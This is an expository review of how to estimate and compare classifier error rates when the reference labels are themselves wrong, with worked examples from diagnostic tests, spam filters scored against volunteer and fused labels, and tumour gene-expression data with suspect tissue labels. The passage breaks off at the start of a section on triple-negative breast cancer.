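Suppose two tests each miss 20% of ill people and give a false alarm for 5% of healthy people, in two populations with prevalences of 20% and 60%. If their errors were independent, both tests would miss the same 4% of ill people. Suppose instead that both miss the same 10%, because some cases are hard for any test. The calculation above then underestimates each test's miss rate as 12% and the prevalences as 18% and 54%, but gives the correct false-alarm rate.

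In effect, the model counts about a tenth of the ill people, those whom both tests tend to miss, as healthy. This error can't be detected from the results, because the wrong solution reproduces all the counts exactly. Corrections that rely on the reference test's known accuracy have the same weakness. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that these corrections failed when the new test and the reference tended to err on the same people, unless that tendency was weak.

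Walter and Irwig report a more general analysis by Vacek (1985), which found that when tests tend to err on the same patients, the Hui–Walter method usually underestimates their error rates and can either overestimate or underestimate prevalence. A new test that tends to err on the same patients as the reference therefore scores better than an equally accurate test that errs on different patients.

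Walter and Irwig discuss several ways to handle tests whose errors tend to coincide. With four or more tests in one population, the data provide at least 15 independent numbers for a model with independent errors. With four tests the model has only 9 unknowns, so a researcher can check whether it fits. The check may have too little power to detect a problem, and a poor fit can have other causes. Another suggestion is to split patients into more uniform groups, for example by severity, so that fewer errors coincide within each group, but this leaves fewer people for each estimate. Thibodeau derived bounds on sensitivity and specificity instead of single estimates. A model can also include the correlation between errors as an additional unknown, as Vacek's did, but it then needs more tests or outside information. If a reference test that works on a different principle is available, using it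 avoids most of the problem.

### Doctors, crowd workers and classifiers as raters

With three tests, a single population is enough, since the data provide seven independent numbers to estimate seven unknowns. The tests can also be human raters. Dawid and Skene proposed the general method in 1979, using five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. It starts with a rough guess at each patient's true class, such as the majority opinion, and estimates each rater's error rates as if the guess were right. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each class for each patient, giving reliable raters more weight. The two steps are repeated until the estimates barely change.

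Walter and Irwig fit this kind of model to the readings of three radiologists who had looked for thickened lung linings on the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. Judged against the majority opinion, the radiologists missed 15%, 25% and 16% of the cases, while the model estimated that they missed 24%, 36% and 25%. The majority opinion understates the miss rates because when two of the three radiologists miss a case, it labels that case healthy.

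The second radiologist looks worst by either method, but the standard errors are between 11 and 17 points, and Walter and Irwig note that the first and third may make the same mistakes. If they do, the model treats their agreement as evidence that they are right and attributes their errors to the second.

Researchers now use the Dawid–Skene method mostly to combine labels from crowd workers, who label items online for small payments. Su (2024) reviews this work in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* and finds much less on testing classifiers than on training them. An early exception used images of Venus, where nobody could check for certain whether a feature was a volcano. To test one scientist's labels, researchers applied the method to the other scientists' labels and treated the result as correct.

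Su objects to treating estimated labels as correct, because errors in those labels then affect the test score. The alternative is to estimate the classifier's accuracy directly, with a range of uncertainty, from the raters' labels and the classifier's answers together. Su compares this to grading a quiz with several badly written answer keys, where a good student's answers also help show which answers are right.

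This idea can be extended so that it needs no human labels. The organiser of a competition could treat every entry as a rater, combine their answers into one set of presumed labels, and score each entry against that set. But classifiers trained on the same data tend to fail on the same items, which makes them poor raters for this purpose. An entry that was right where most of the others were wrong would lose points. Su cites a 2018 comparison by Holodnak and colleagues, using real and simulated data, in which methods that assume independent errors estimated accuracy less reliably as the labellers' errors became more closely linked.

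## Spam filters scored with users' mistaken labels

The best spam filters make fewer mistakes than the people who label the mail. A good filter trained on accurate labels misclassifies fewer than 0.5% of messages, while people misclassify 3% to 7% in the studies that Cormack and Kołcz cite. If a good filter is scored against people's labels, most of its measured errors are therefore the labellers' mistakes.

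Cormack and Kołcz give an example of two filters whose true error rates are 0.5% and 1.0%, scored on labels of which 6% are wrong. In 10,000 messages, 600 labels are wrong and the better filter makes 50 mistakes. If all 50 fall on wrongly labelled messages, they count as correct, and only the other 550 wrongly labelled messages count as errors. If none do, the 50 mistakes are added to the 600 wrong labels, giving 650 errors. The filter's measured error rate can therefore range from 5.5% to 6.5%, and the other filter's from 5.0% to 7.0%, so the worse filter can get the better score.

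If the filters' errors were independent of the users' labelling errors, only 3 of the better filter's 50 mistakes and 6 of the other's 100 would fall on wrongly labelled messages. The measured error rates would be 6.44% and 6.88%, so the better filter would still score better. The comparison depends heavily on how often a filter and the users misclassify the same messages.

### How many noisy labels equal one clean label

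Lam and Stork asked how many noisy test items provide as much information about a classifier's true error rate as one clean item, given a known flip rate and independent errors. With N clean items, the estimate of the true rate e has a variance of e(1 − e)/N. With N noisy items, the corrected estimate (m − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) has a variance of m(1 − m)/[(1 − 2ρ)²N]. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of noisy items per clean one:

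m(1 − m) / [(1 − 2ρ)² e(1 − e)]

At a flip rate of 6%, the number of noisy labels needed to match the precision of one clean label is 1.8 for a classifier with a true error rate of 10%, 2.5 at 5%, 8.4 at 1% and 15.6 at 0.5%. Lam and Stork describe this number as surprisingly low for realistic rates. Their description fits classifiers that are wrong 5% or 10% of the time, but not spam filters. Measuring a true error rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points either way takes about 19,000 clean labels or 300,000 noisy ones. Noisy labels are so inefficient at this rate because only 47 of the 644 apparent errors in 10,000 messages are real mistakes by the filter.

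Here too, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the flip rate. Assuming 5.5% instead of 6% would roughly double it, to 1.1%. *Cleaning Crowdsourced Labels Using Oracles For Supervised Learning*, by Dolatshah, Teoh and colleagues, describes a simple way to measure the flip rate by mixing some items with known labels into the workers' queue. The workers can't tell which items these are, so their mistakes on them should be typical.

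Ranking two filters takes far fewer messages than measuring the performance of either one. At the same 6% flip rate, a paired comparison needs only 1.3 times as many messages as it would with clean labels.

### Four labels for each message

The experiment used a public collection of 92,189 emails from the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations for search and filtering software. The legitimate emails came from the energy company Enron, whose mail became public during a criminal investigation. The organisers labelled the collection carefully by running several existing spam filters and asking people to judge the messages on which the filters disagreed.

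The other labels came from volunteers. *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a website that showed visitors random messages from the collection and asked them to click "spam", "ham" or "not sure". Cormack and Kołcz kept the 80,476 messages with at least two votes and drew two votes at random for each. They trained the filters on the first vote and used the second as an independent opinion.

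The two volunteers disagreed with each other on 10.1% of the messages, and each disagreed with the careful label on 6.9%. If the volunteers err independently and equally often, each has an error rate of about 5.3%, close to Cormack and Kołcz's estimate of 5.2%. If the careful labels' errors were also independent of the volunteers', the careful labels would have an error rate of 1.7%. Cormack and Kołcz put it at 2.7%, because they infer that the organisers and the volunteers tended to mislabel the same messages. With error rates of 5.2% and 2.7%, a volunteer and the careful label would both be wrong on about 0.5% of messages, compared with 0.14% if their errors were independent.

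The volunteers' mistakes also followed patterns. Judged by the careful labels, they marked 10.5% of the ham as spam but only 4.2% of the spam as ham. Graham-Cumming found that many took genuine e-cards and a US Airways marketing message for spam, and that many thought a fraudulent PayPal message was genuine. The volunteers were reading other people's mail and had no good way to know whether the recipient had asked for the airline's offers. They also caught some errors in the careful labels, including a message to an alumni mailing list that the organisers had recorded as spam.

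Cormack and Kołcz define a message's true class as the majority opinion of an imaginary, infinitely large crowd of such volunteers. By that definition, the volunteers make only random errors, and the careful labels are biased, since they mark 57.5% of messages as spam and the volunteers mark 59.6%. (The 57.5% comes from the paper's counts. The paper itself gives 57.1%, which is outside its own confidence interval.) Oddly for a spam filter's test set, a PayPal fraud counts as ham under this definition if most volunteers trust it.

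The fourth label came from the filters. For each message, Cormack and Kołcz converted every filter's score to a common scale, based on how many spam messages scored no higher and how many ham messages scored no lower. They then used logistic regression to weight the filters and combine their scores into a single label. They call the result a "pseudo-gold" standard.

### What the filters scored

Each filter classified the messages in order of arrival, learning from the first volunteer's label after each one. The 17 filters included naive Bayes, logistic regression, online SVMs and data-compression models. Some were variants meant to tolerate wrong training labels, such as ensembles of eight copies, each trained on a different eighth of the messages. To make the error rates comparable, Cormack and Kołcz set each filter's threshold so that it misclassified the same share of spam as of ham.

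| Filter | Volunteers' labels | Careful labels | Fused labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, strong penalty | 6.76% | 1.82% | 0.85% |
| Logistic regression, ensemble | 6.88% | 2.08% | 1.23% |
| Logistic regression, slow learning | 6.90% | 2.13% | 1.26% |
| Compression model | 7.26% | 2.75% | 1.79% |
| Bogofilter | 7.35% | 2.88% | 2.01% |
| Logistic regression, standard | 8.30% | 4.27% | 3.61% |
| Naive Bayes | 8.64% | 4.62% | 3.60% |
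| SVM, weak penalty | 9.71% | 5.99% | 5.37% |

The best and worst filters are the same SVM with different values of C, the inverse of a penalty on large weights. Lowering C from 100 to 0.1 moved the SVM from last place to first under all three label sets, which agrees with the theory that a linear SVM copes with flipped training labels only under a strong penalty. The measured improvement depends heavily on the labels used for scoring. The error rate at C = 100 is 1.4 times the rate at C = 0.1 with the volunteers' labels, 3.3 times with the careful labels and 6.3 times with the fused labels.

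None of the three columns gives the true error rates. Lam and Stork derived lower and upper bounds on the true rate that allow for the classifier and the labeller erring on the same items. With two classes, counting as in the example of 10,000 messages gives bounds of |m − ρ| and m + ρ. For the best SVM, the bounds are 1.6% and 12.0% with the volunteers' labels (m = 6.76%, ρ = 5.2%), and 0.9% and 4.5% with the careful labels (m = 1.82%, ρ = 2.7%). Cormack and Kołcz settle on a range of about 0.9% to 3.6%, which also contains the plausible values for the second-best filter.

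### Do the filters and the volunteers err on the same messages?

Kołcz and Cormack (2009) found that errors in email labels depend substantially on the content of the message, and that people tend to mislabel the messages that confidence-based checks flag as suspicious.

The scores give a rough measure of the overlap between the filters' mistakes and the volunteers'. The gap between the best and the worst SVM is 4.17 points with the careful labels and 2.95 with the volunteers'. Independent label errors at a rate of 5.2% would have reduced it only to about 3.7 points. If the careful labels are right, about 15% of the worst filter's additional mistakes fell on messages that the volunteer also got wrong, roughly three times what chance would produce. The figure is 17% if the fused labels are taken as the truth instead.

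*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* reports a similar pattern in quite different data. Two labellers disagreed on 3.5% of the test items, and these items accounted for 11% of the mistakes by the language encoder Laya.

An overlap of 17% is too small to reverse a ranking by error rate if it is the same for every filter. When a share s of each filter's mistakes falls on wrongly labelled messages, the measured gap between two filters is 1 − 2s times the true gap, so the order changes only when s exceeds one half. At 17%, the gap shrinks by about a third. A ranking is more at risk when the share differs between filters. In the example with true error rates of 0.5% and 1.0%, the two filters would have the same measured error rate if the better filter's mistakes were independent of the label errors and 28% of the worse filter's mistakes fell on wrongly labelled messages.

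Graham-Cumming warned that nobody can say whether a filter with a measured accuracy of 99.2% is better than one with 98.5% without knowing the margin of error in the labels, which he put at up to 2%. Random label errors would not justify this pessimism, since they preserve the filters' order. But if 2% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect filter would have a measured error rate of 2%, and these filters have rates of only 0.8% and 1.5%. Either the labels would have to be more accurate than he feared, or the filters would have to be reproducing their mistakes.

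### Ranking filters with a noisy adjudicator

One remedy is to compare the filters in pairs. When two filters disagree about a message, exactly one of them is right. Given enough messages, an adjudicator who is right more than half the time will side with the better filter more often, even if the adjudicator is less accurate than the filters. *Binary Classifier Evaluation Without Ground Truth* develops the same idea into a generalised McNemar's test that needs only a better-than-random reference, and applies it to software that separates ink from paper in scanned documents.

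Cormack and Kołcz first tried this on the labels. Of the 5,535 messages on which the first volunteer and the careful labels disagreed, the second volunteer agreed with the careful label on 4,068 and with the first volunteer on 1,467, so a judge who made mistakes still correctly identified the more accurate labels. They then ran three tournaments among the 17 filters, each with a different set of human labels as adjudicator. The strong-penalty SVM came first and the weak-penalty SVM last in all three, and wherever two tournaments ordered a pair of filters differently, the difference was not significant.

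The careful labels separated the filters less well than the noisy ones. With the careful labels, 82% of the 136 pairs differed significantly, compared with 90% and 88% with the two sets of volunteers' labels. A likely reason is that the filters had learned the volunteers' idea of spam, so filters that had learned it better than others agreed more often with another volunteer than with the organisers.

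That explanation also suggests the method's main weakness, which is that the adjudicator may share the filter's mistakes. The strong-penalty SVM beat even the careful labels when the second volunteer adjudicated (p < 0.003), and Cormack and Kołcz take this to mean that the filter is more accurate than the organisers. But the SVM had learned from volunteers. If it learned that airline marketing is spam and the adjudicator thinks so too, the adjudicator will side with it even when the recipient was a customer of the airline, although the organisers' definition of spam excludes mail from a sender with a current relationship to the recipient. The adjudicator is independent of the SVM only if the majority of volunteers is right by definition.

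Paired comparison is also limited because it ranks the filters without giving their error rates, and because the ranking is sensitive to where each filter sets its threshold. It tends to penalise a filter that deliberately lets some spam through to protect ham. Adjusting the thresholds first makes the comparison fairer but removes any credit for caution that many users would want.

### How accurate are the fused labels?

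The second remedy, the fused labels, provides error rates without anyone having to read the messages, which matters when the mail is private. To check the fused labels, Cormack and Kołcz compared them with the best single filter, the strong-penalty SVM. The fused labels were clearly more accurate when judged against the careful labels, but the difference was not significant when judged by the second volunteer.

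This makes the SVM's 0.85% hard to interpret. If the fused labels and the SVM are about equally accurate and differ on 0.85% of messages, each is wrong on about half of those, or 0.43% of all messages. The SVM's true error rate also includes any messages that both get wrong, and comparing the two cannot show how many there are. The true rate could therefore be below 0.85% or well above it.

The volunteers' labels suggest that it is above. The SVM's error rate against them was 6.76%, and if only 5.2% of those labels are wrong, the filter must be wrong on at least 1.6% of messages. The two figures can be reconciled if the volunteers' errors cluster, because the 5.2% assumes that volunteers are equally likely to err on every message. Suppose instead that they err 40% of the time on a doubtful 6% of messages and 4% of the time on the rest. Two volunteers would still disagree on 10.1% of messages,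 but 6.2% of their labels would be wrong, and a true rate of 0.85% would be possible. Some clustering seems very likely, since so much of the trouble came from e-cards and marketing mail. The different thresholds used with each label set may also explain part of the discrepancy.

### An earlier finding about natural noise

Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, found that wrong training labels could harm or even break the leading spam filters. Their remedies worked when they flipped labels at random, but real users' mistakes remained a difficult problem. For example, an SVM with a stronger penalty did well with random flips but was mediocre with users' mistakes.

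The 2009 experiment reproduced the mediocre result only with human labels and AUC as the measure. The table gives the area above the curve, 1 − AUC, as a percentage, so lower is better.

| Filter | Volunteers' labels | Careful labels | Fused labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, strong penalty | 4.02 | 0.30 | 0.041 |
| Logistic regression, ensemble | 3.40 | 0.14 | 0.051 |
| Logistic regression, slow learning | 3.33 | 0.14 | 0.052 |
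| Bogofilter | 4.51 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| SVM, weak penalty | 5.56 | 2.06 | 1.5 |

The strong-penalty SVM ranked eighth of the 17 filters when scored against the volunteers' labels, tied for eighth against the careful labels, and ranked first against the fused labels. But by error rate and in the tournaments, it ranked first whichever labels were used as the truth.

Label errors that are independent of the filters' errors can't produce such a change, because they preserve the order of AUCs, as they did for the medical tests. They would also have raised every filter's figure in the first column to at least 5.6, but 16 of the 17 were below 4.9. Some label errors must therefore have affected this SVM more than its rivals. This can easily happen with AUC, because the effect of a wrong label depends on how extreme the filter's score is. A spam message recorded as ham has little effect if its score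 is near the middle, but if the filter gives it the highest score of all, it counts as an error in every pair it belongs to. About 90 such messages among the 34,208 that the organisers recorded as ham would account for the whole difference between 0.30 and 0.041.

Cormack and Kołcz concluded that errors in the evaluation labels had substantially distorted Sculley and Cormack's earlier finding. With the fused labels, the AUCs closely resembled those the earlier paper had reported for random flips, and Cormack and Kołcz argue that filters do about as well with natural mistakes as with random ones.

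Their explanation is plausible, partly because the earlier comparison was uneven. A filter trained on the organisers' labels, with some flipped at random, was scored against the same idea of spam it had learned. A filter trained on natural labels learned the volunteers' idea of spam and lost points wherever the organisers disagreed.

But the fused labels may be too lenient. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, warn that if one mechanism labelled all the data, high accuracy on a held-out part may only mean that the classifier has learned the mechanism's systematic errors. The fusion learned from the volunteers' labels, as the filters did. If volunteers regularly mistake e-cards for spam, the filters learn the mistake, the fused labels repeat it, and the filters' scores don't fall. Natural mistakes could be harder for filters than random ones because they are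 systematic, and fused labels can't reveal this harm. The evidence against the earlier finding is therefore weak for misconceptions that volunteers share, though good for their random slips.

### Do fused labels favour filters that resemble the group?

Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge that their filters may share mistakes, a problem they call "group think", because all the filters use only the text of the message. The fused labels would then contain those mistakes.

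Suppose five similar filters make the same 10 mistakes in 1,000 messages, and a sixth, built on a different principle, makes 8 mistakes on other messages. If the filters' majority vote decides the labels, the labels will contain the same 10 mistakes. The five similar filters will then have a measured error rate of 0%, and the sixth, which is the most accurate, will have one of 1.8%.

They reply that the concern mainly affects the size of the reported error rates, because paired comparison is insensitive to it. If a radically new filter found errors in the fused labels, an adjudicator could discover this. In the example, an independent adjudicator who is wrong 5% of the time would side with the sixth filter on an average of 9.9 of the 18 contested messages, and with the group on 8.1. Over 80,000 messages that would be 792 to 648, a clearly significant lead. The reply fails if the adjudicator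 tends to make the same mistakes as the group. An adjudicator who repeated the group's mistake on 4 of the 10 messages it got wrong would side with the sixth filter on only 6.4 of the 18.

Six of the 17 filters are versions of the same logistic regression, so if resemblance mattered most, these six should gain the most when fused labels replace the careful ones. Their error rates fall by 0.66 to 0.88 points, less than those of naive Bayes (1.02), the strong-penalty SVM (0.97) and the compression model (0.96), so the largest family had no special advantage. The fused labels could still be biased, because the regression that combines the scores gives more weight to the more useful filters, regardless of how many similar ones there are. If it relied mostly on the strong-penalty SVM, that filter was partly scored against its own output.

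In a second collection, of 198,574 messages labelled by their recipients, fused labels lowered the error rates of all 11 filters tested, from 4.5% to 1.1% for the best and from 10.5% to 7.9% for the worst, without changing their order. Cormack and Kołcz consider this consistent with many random errors in the recipients' labels. Group think would also lower the error rates, and this collection has no careful labels or second votes to separate the two explanations. The strong-penalty SVM was not among the 11 filters, so the evidence for its change of rank comes from only one collection.

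Researchers who evaluate search engines have tested the idea more directly. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, recount that scores based on documents drawn at random from the competing systems' own results correlated well with scores based on human judgments, but were less reliable for the best systems. Another method, which scored each system by how much its results overlapped with the others', did about as well. It works as long as good systems resemble each other more than bad ones do.

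Jung and Lease estimated the scores of ten classifiers that had judged whether documents were relevant to a query, then checked the estimates against 1,000 expert labels. Estimates made from the classifiers' outputs alone were good on three of four measures, and surprisingly good even for classifiers that differed from the rest. Adding crowd workers' labels significantly improved the ranking of the classifiers but not the estimated scores. Scoring the classifiers against their majority vote worked significantly worse than drawing a random classifier's answer for each document, scoring all the classifiers against those answers, and averaging over 1,000 such draws.

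An evaluator can also look for shared mistakes before fusing anything. If three classifiers make independent errors, the evaluator can estimate all their error rates without true labels, as with three medical tests. Four classifiers form four possible trios, and the estimates from different trios should agree. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) reports that error correlations were small when the trios agreed and large when they didn't, but it doesn't establish how the size of the disagreement relates to that of the correlations. The check would miss mistakes that all four classifiers make together, because every trio would agree on the same wrong answer. Such mistakes are the main concern for spam filters trained on the same volunteers' votes.

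## Tumour classifiers and doubtful tissue labels

The email collections had tens of thousands of messages, enough to rank spam filters even with noisy labels. Tumour studies often have fewer than 100 tissue samples, because suitable patients are scarce and each sample is expensive to prepare. In 1999, Alon, Barka and colleagues published a much-used example in *Broad patterns of gene expression revealed by clustering analysis*, with 40 tumour samples and 22 normal ones from colon cancer patients and the activity of 2,000 genes in each. Each disagreement between a classifier and a recorded label changes the error rate on these 62 samples by 1.6 percentage points.

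### The suspect samples

Nine of the 62 labels are in doubt. *Detecting potential labeling errors in microarrays by data perturbation* (Malossini, Blanzieri and Ng, 2006) lists five samples recorded as tumours (T2, T30, T33, T36 and T37) and four recorded as normal (N8, N12, N34 and N36). When Alon and colleagues grouped the samples by gene activity alone, eight of the nine were outliers. The same eight had an unusual muscle index, which is the average activity of 17 gene fragments typical of smooth muscle. Normal biopsies usually include some muscle from the colon wall, so their index should be high and that of tumours low. The ninth sample, N36, is on the list only because its index is low for normal tissue.

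This shows that the samples are unusual, but not that their labels are wrong. A tumour biopsy that includes some of the colon wall is still a tumour biopsy, and pathologists examined the tissue before labelling it. In another colorectal study, *Gene expression signatures for colorectal cancer microsatellite status and HNPCC*, six tumours fell into the group of normal samples and three normal samples into a group of tumours. The muscle index was unusual in only three of these nine, and the researchers kept all the tumours in their analysis. According to *Application of Gene Shaving and Mixture Models*, the laboratory also changed its protocol for the colon arrays after the first 11 patients, which could make some samples look odd for reasons unrelated to disease.

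Patient 36 may be the strongest case for a real labelling error. The sample numbers seem to identify patients, since one normal sample is called N39 although there are only 22 normal samples. If so, T36 and N36 come from the same person. Each looks like the opposite class, which would be explained if somebody swapped the two specimens.

A second data set, from West and colleagues, has 49 breast tumours and 7,129 genes. The classes are oestrogen-receptor positive and negative, and nine labels are again in doubt. For five, the staining test that supplied the label conflicts with a later protein test, the immunoblot. Three others were recorded as negative but have high activity in genes that oestrogen switches on, and the ninth is simply uncertain. The evidence on the first five is better than any for the colon samples because it doesn't come from the gene measurements that the classifiers use.

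### Published error rates on the colon data

*Tissue Classification with Gene Expression Profiles* (Ben-Dor, Bruhn and colleagues, 2000) compared several methods by leave-one-out testing, which trains a classifier on 61 samples, uses it to classify the remaining one, and repeats this for every sample. Some of the methods could leave a sample unclassified if it was close to the boundary between classes. Malossini and colleagues also used leave-one-out testing, but their linear SVM classified every sample.

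In *Label-Noise Robust Logistic Regression and Its Applications*, Bootkrajang and Kabán trained on 52 samples, tested on 10, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. They always put the samples with suspect labels in the training set, so they tested only on samples with undisputed labels. In *On the statistical assessment of classifiers using DNA microarray data* (2006), Ancona, Maglietta and colleagues used a different set of colon tissue samples, from 25 patients, and one experienced pathologist reviewed every sample to confirm its diagnosis.

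| Method | Source | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All 62 samples scored* | | | |
| Clustering | Ben-Dor and colleagues | 11.3% | 0% |
| Linear SVM | Ben-Dor and colleagues | 12.9% | 9.7% |
| Boosting, 100 rounds | Ben-Dor and colleagues | 17.7% | 9.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | Ben-Dor and colleagues | 19.4% | 0% |
| Linear SVM | Malossini and colleagues | 19% | 0% |
| *Suspects left out of the test* | | | |
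| Logistic regression, LASSO-type penalty, flip probabilities | Bootkrajang and Kabán | 2.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | Bootkrajang and Kabán | 3.7% | 0% |
| SVM | Bootkrajang and Kabán | 4.1% | 0% |
| *Other colon data, confirmed labels* | | | |
| SVM | Ancona and colleagues | 11% | 0% |
| Ridge regression | Ancona and colleagues | 14% | 0% |

The choice of test samples matters more here than the choice of method. The LASSO-type method's 2.1% can't be compared with the linear SVM's 12.9% or 19%, because only the SVM figures include the samples with suspect labels. The two SVM results, both on all 62 samples, are also closer than they look. The SVM with the 12.9% error rate got 8 samples wrong and left 6 unclassified. If it had guessed on those 6 and got half right, it would have made 11 errors, or 18%.

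If all nine doubtful labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would have a measured error rate of 9/62, or 14.5%. Clustering had a lower measured error rate, so it must have agreed with at least two of the wrong labels. By the bounds that allow for shared mistakes, clustering would then have made between 2 and 16 real errors and nearest neighbour between 3 and 21. These ranges overlap, so the doubtful labels alone are enough to make the ranking uncertain.

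The small sample also makes the comparison uncertain. Ben-Dor and colleagues describe clustering as significantly better than the other methods on these data, but it made 7 errors and nearest neighbour made 12. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if nearest neighbour repeated all seven of clustering's errors and added five of its own. Even then, five tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way 6% of the time.

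Ancona and colleagues' results suggest that wrong labels aren't needed to explain error rates above 10%. Their SVM's error rate fell from 18% with 15 training samples to 11% with 35, so much of the error came from too little data. I would attribute the methods' similar scores on the 62 colon samples mainly to the small sample, with the doubtful labels adding to the errors. There are too few samples to show whether the methods are equally accurate.

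### Flipping one label to test another

Malossini and colleagues look for mislabelled samples by checking whether a classifier keeps predicting a label different from the recorded one when the training data change slightly. The procedure flips the label of one sample, leaves out a second, trains a linear SVM on the rest and classifies the second sample. For each left-out sample, it repeats this with every other sample flipped in turn, and once with no label flipped. On the colon data, this gives 62 predictions per sample and takes 62 × 62 = 3,844 SVMs.

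A sample is considered suspect if at least n/2 + 1.5√n of its n predictions contradict its recorded label, which is 43 of 62 for the colon data. This threshold is three standard deviations above the expected number of heads in 62 independent tosses of a fair coin. But the 62 SVMs share nearly all their training data and are far from independent, so the threshold is a rule of thumb rather than a significance test.

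On the colon data, the method flagged six of the nine suspects, missing T37, N8 and N12, and it also flagged N2 and N28. On the breast data, it flagged five of the nine suspects and no other samples. Ordinary leave-one-out testing on the colon data rejected the labels of 11 samples, seven of them on the suspect list. The extra work of flipping labels therefore avoided flagging two unlisted samples, T8 and N29, but missed N12, a suspect that leave-one-out testing had caught.

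These hits are less impressive than they seem, because the colon list came from gene activity, and a classifier that uses the same measurements is likely to find the same outliers. Flipping labels deliberately gives a cleaner test. Malossini and colleagues first deleted every sample that any earlier study had suspected. They then flipped a tenth of the remaining labels and ran the method, repeating this 100 times. They did the same with simulated data.

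| Data | Labels flipped | Average number flagged | Share of flagged samples that were flipped | Share of flipped samples that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 4 of 40 | 5.0 | 78% | 92% |
| Colon | 5 of 51 | 7.7 | 62% | 91% |
| Leukaemia | 7 of 70 | 10.8 | 60% | 91% |
| Simulated, 20 of 100 genes useful | 3 of 30 | 3.4 | 88% | 93% |
| Simulated, 20 of 2,000 genes useful | 3 of 30 | 5.4 | 37% | 56% |
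| Simulated, 5 of 2,000 genes useful | 3 of 30 | 9.1 | 11% | 32% |

The method finds nearly all the flipped labels in the real data, but about three of every eight colon samples it flags have correct labels. It works much less well when only a few genes are useful. The real-data results are probably optimistic, because deleting the suspect samples beforehand removed those most likely to cause false alarms. A randomly flipped label on a typical tumour is also much easier to detect than a wrong label on an ambiguous one.

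A second version tests whether flipping a sample's label improves the predictions for the other samples. It found only about half of the flipped labels in the real data, with more false alarms. This version flips each sample's label only once, whereas the first gives each sample many votes.

In *An Integrated Approach for Identifying Wrongly Labelled Samples*, Leung, Chang and Hung use a stricter test for suspect samples. They leave out one sample at a time, select genes afresh from the others and train three classifiers. The sample is a suspect only if all three predictions differ from its label. They delete the suspects and repeat the process until no new ones appear. With six labels flipped in the cleaned colon data, 97% of the samples they flagged had flipped labels, and they found 98% of the flips.

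They also report finding all nine doubtful colon samples, but this is questionable because two of their tables list different normal suspects. One lists N8, N12, N34 and N36, and the other lists N2, N8, N18 and N20. If the second table numbers the 22 normal samples in order, its N18 and N20 could be the first table's N34 and N36, but its N2 can't be N12. The method therefore probably missed N12 and flagged N2, as three earlier methods had done.

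### Logistic regression with flip probabilities

Instead of looking for wrong labels first, a model can allow for them while it learns. Ordinary logistic regression turns a sample's score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that it belongs to class 1, here tumour. Let ρ1 be the probability that a tumour is recorded as normal, and ρ0 the probability that normal tissue is recorded as a tumour. Then

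P(recorded 1) = (1 − ρ1)p + ρ0(1 − p)

The first term covers tumours with correct labels, and the second covers normal samples with wrong ones. The model assumes class-dependent flips.

The extra term limits the influence of any one sample. Suppose a sample is recorded as a tumour, but the model computes p = 0.001 from its genes. Ordinary logistic regression gives it a loss of −ln 0.001 = 6.9, and would change the weights considerably to reduce that loss. With the extra term and both flip probabilities at 10%, the recorded label has a probability of 0.101, so the loss is only 2.3. The loss for such a sample can't exceed −ln ρ0, however small p is.

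Bootkrajang and Kabán fit the model by alternating between two steps. They adjust the weights to make the recorded labels as likely as possible while holding the flip probabilities fixed, then re-estimate the flip probabilities while holding the weights fixed. The second step resembles how the Dawid–Skene method estimates raters' error rates, but each sample's probability of being a tumour depends on its genes as well as its recorded label. The new ρ1, for example, is the expected number of tumours recorded as normal divided by the expected number of tumours. Neither step can make the fit worse, so the procedure converges, but it may reach different solutions from different starting points.

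With 2,000 genes and 62 samples, some set of weights fits every recorded label perfectly. Without a penalty on the weights, the model could therefore fit the data equally well with both flip probabilities at zero. With a penalty, treating a few labels as wrong gives a better value of the training objective than fitting them.

Bootkrajang and Kabán use a LASSO-type penalty, the sum of α|w| over the weights, with a separate α for each gene. They put a prior distribution on each α and average over it, which gives α ≈ 1/|w|. A gene with a weight of 2 therefore has a penalty of 0.5 per unit of weight, while a gene with a weight of 0.01 has a penalty of 100 per unit and soon drops out. They use this method instead of choosing the strength of the penalty on held-out samples because those samples may have wrong labels too, and the two flip probabilities differ.

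On the colon data, the best of 20 runs rejected the labels of seven of the nine suspects (all but T2 and T37) and no other labels. Three of the 20 runs rejected T2's label, and none rejected T37's. The runs differed only in their starting values, so those values affect which of the suspects' labels are rejected.

The model is less sure of these rejections than a list of names implies. Bootkrajang and Kabán reject a label when the classifier gives the other class a probability above one half, without considering what the recorded label itself contributes. For T36, their strongest suspect, the classifier gives normal tissue a probability of 76%. They put the share of normal samples recorded as tumours at about 20% and the reverse at about 10%. With those rates, the probability that T36's label is wrong is

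0.2 × 0.76 / (0.2 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.24) = 41%

By the same calculation, none of the seven labels is more likely to be wrong than right, and N36's label has a 16% chance of being wrong. The calculation favours the recorded labels because they were also used to fit the weights. The samples deserve a second look from a pathologist, but the model alone doesn't justify changing their labels.

Bootkrajang and Kabán tested the flip-probability model on images with naturally occurring label errors. They collected 1,040 pictures by searching the web for "bike" and "not bike", then labelled them by hand and found that 183 of the search engine's labels were wrong. They trained the classifiers on the search engine's labels and tested them on the manual ones. The flip-probability model had an error rate of 15.7%, compared with 18.1% for ordinary logistic regression.

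### Triple-negative breast cancer

The same model performs worse in a much larger cancer data set. Triple-negative breast tumours lack oestrogen receptors, progesterone receptors and the protein HER2, and they need different treatment from other breast cancers. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, 28 of 924 patients have contradictory HER2 test results, so their labels are doubtful.

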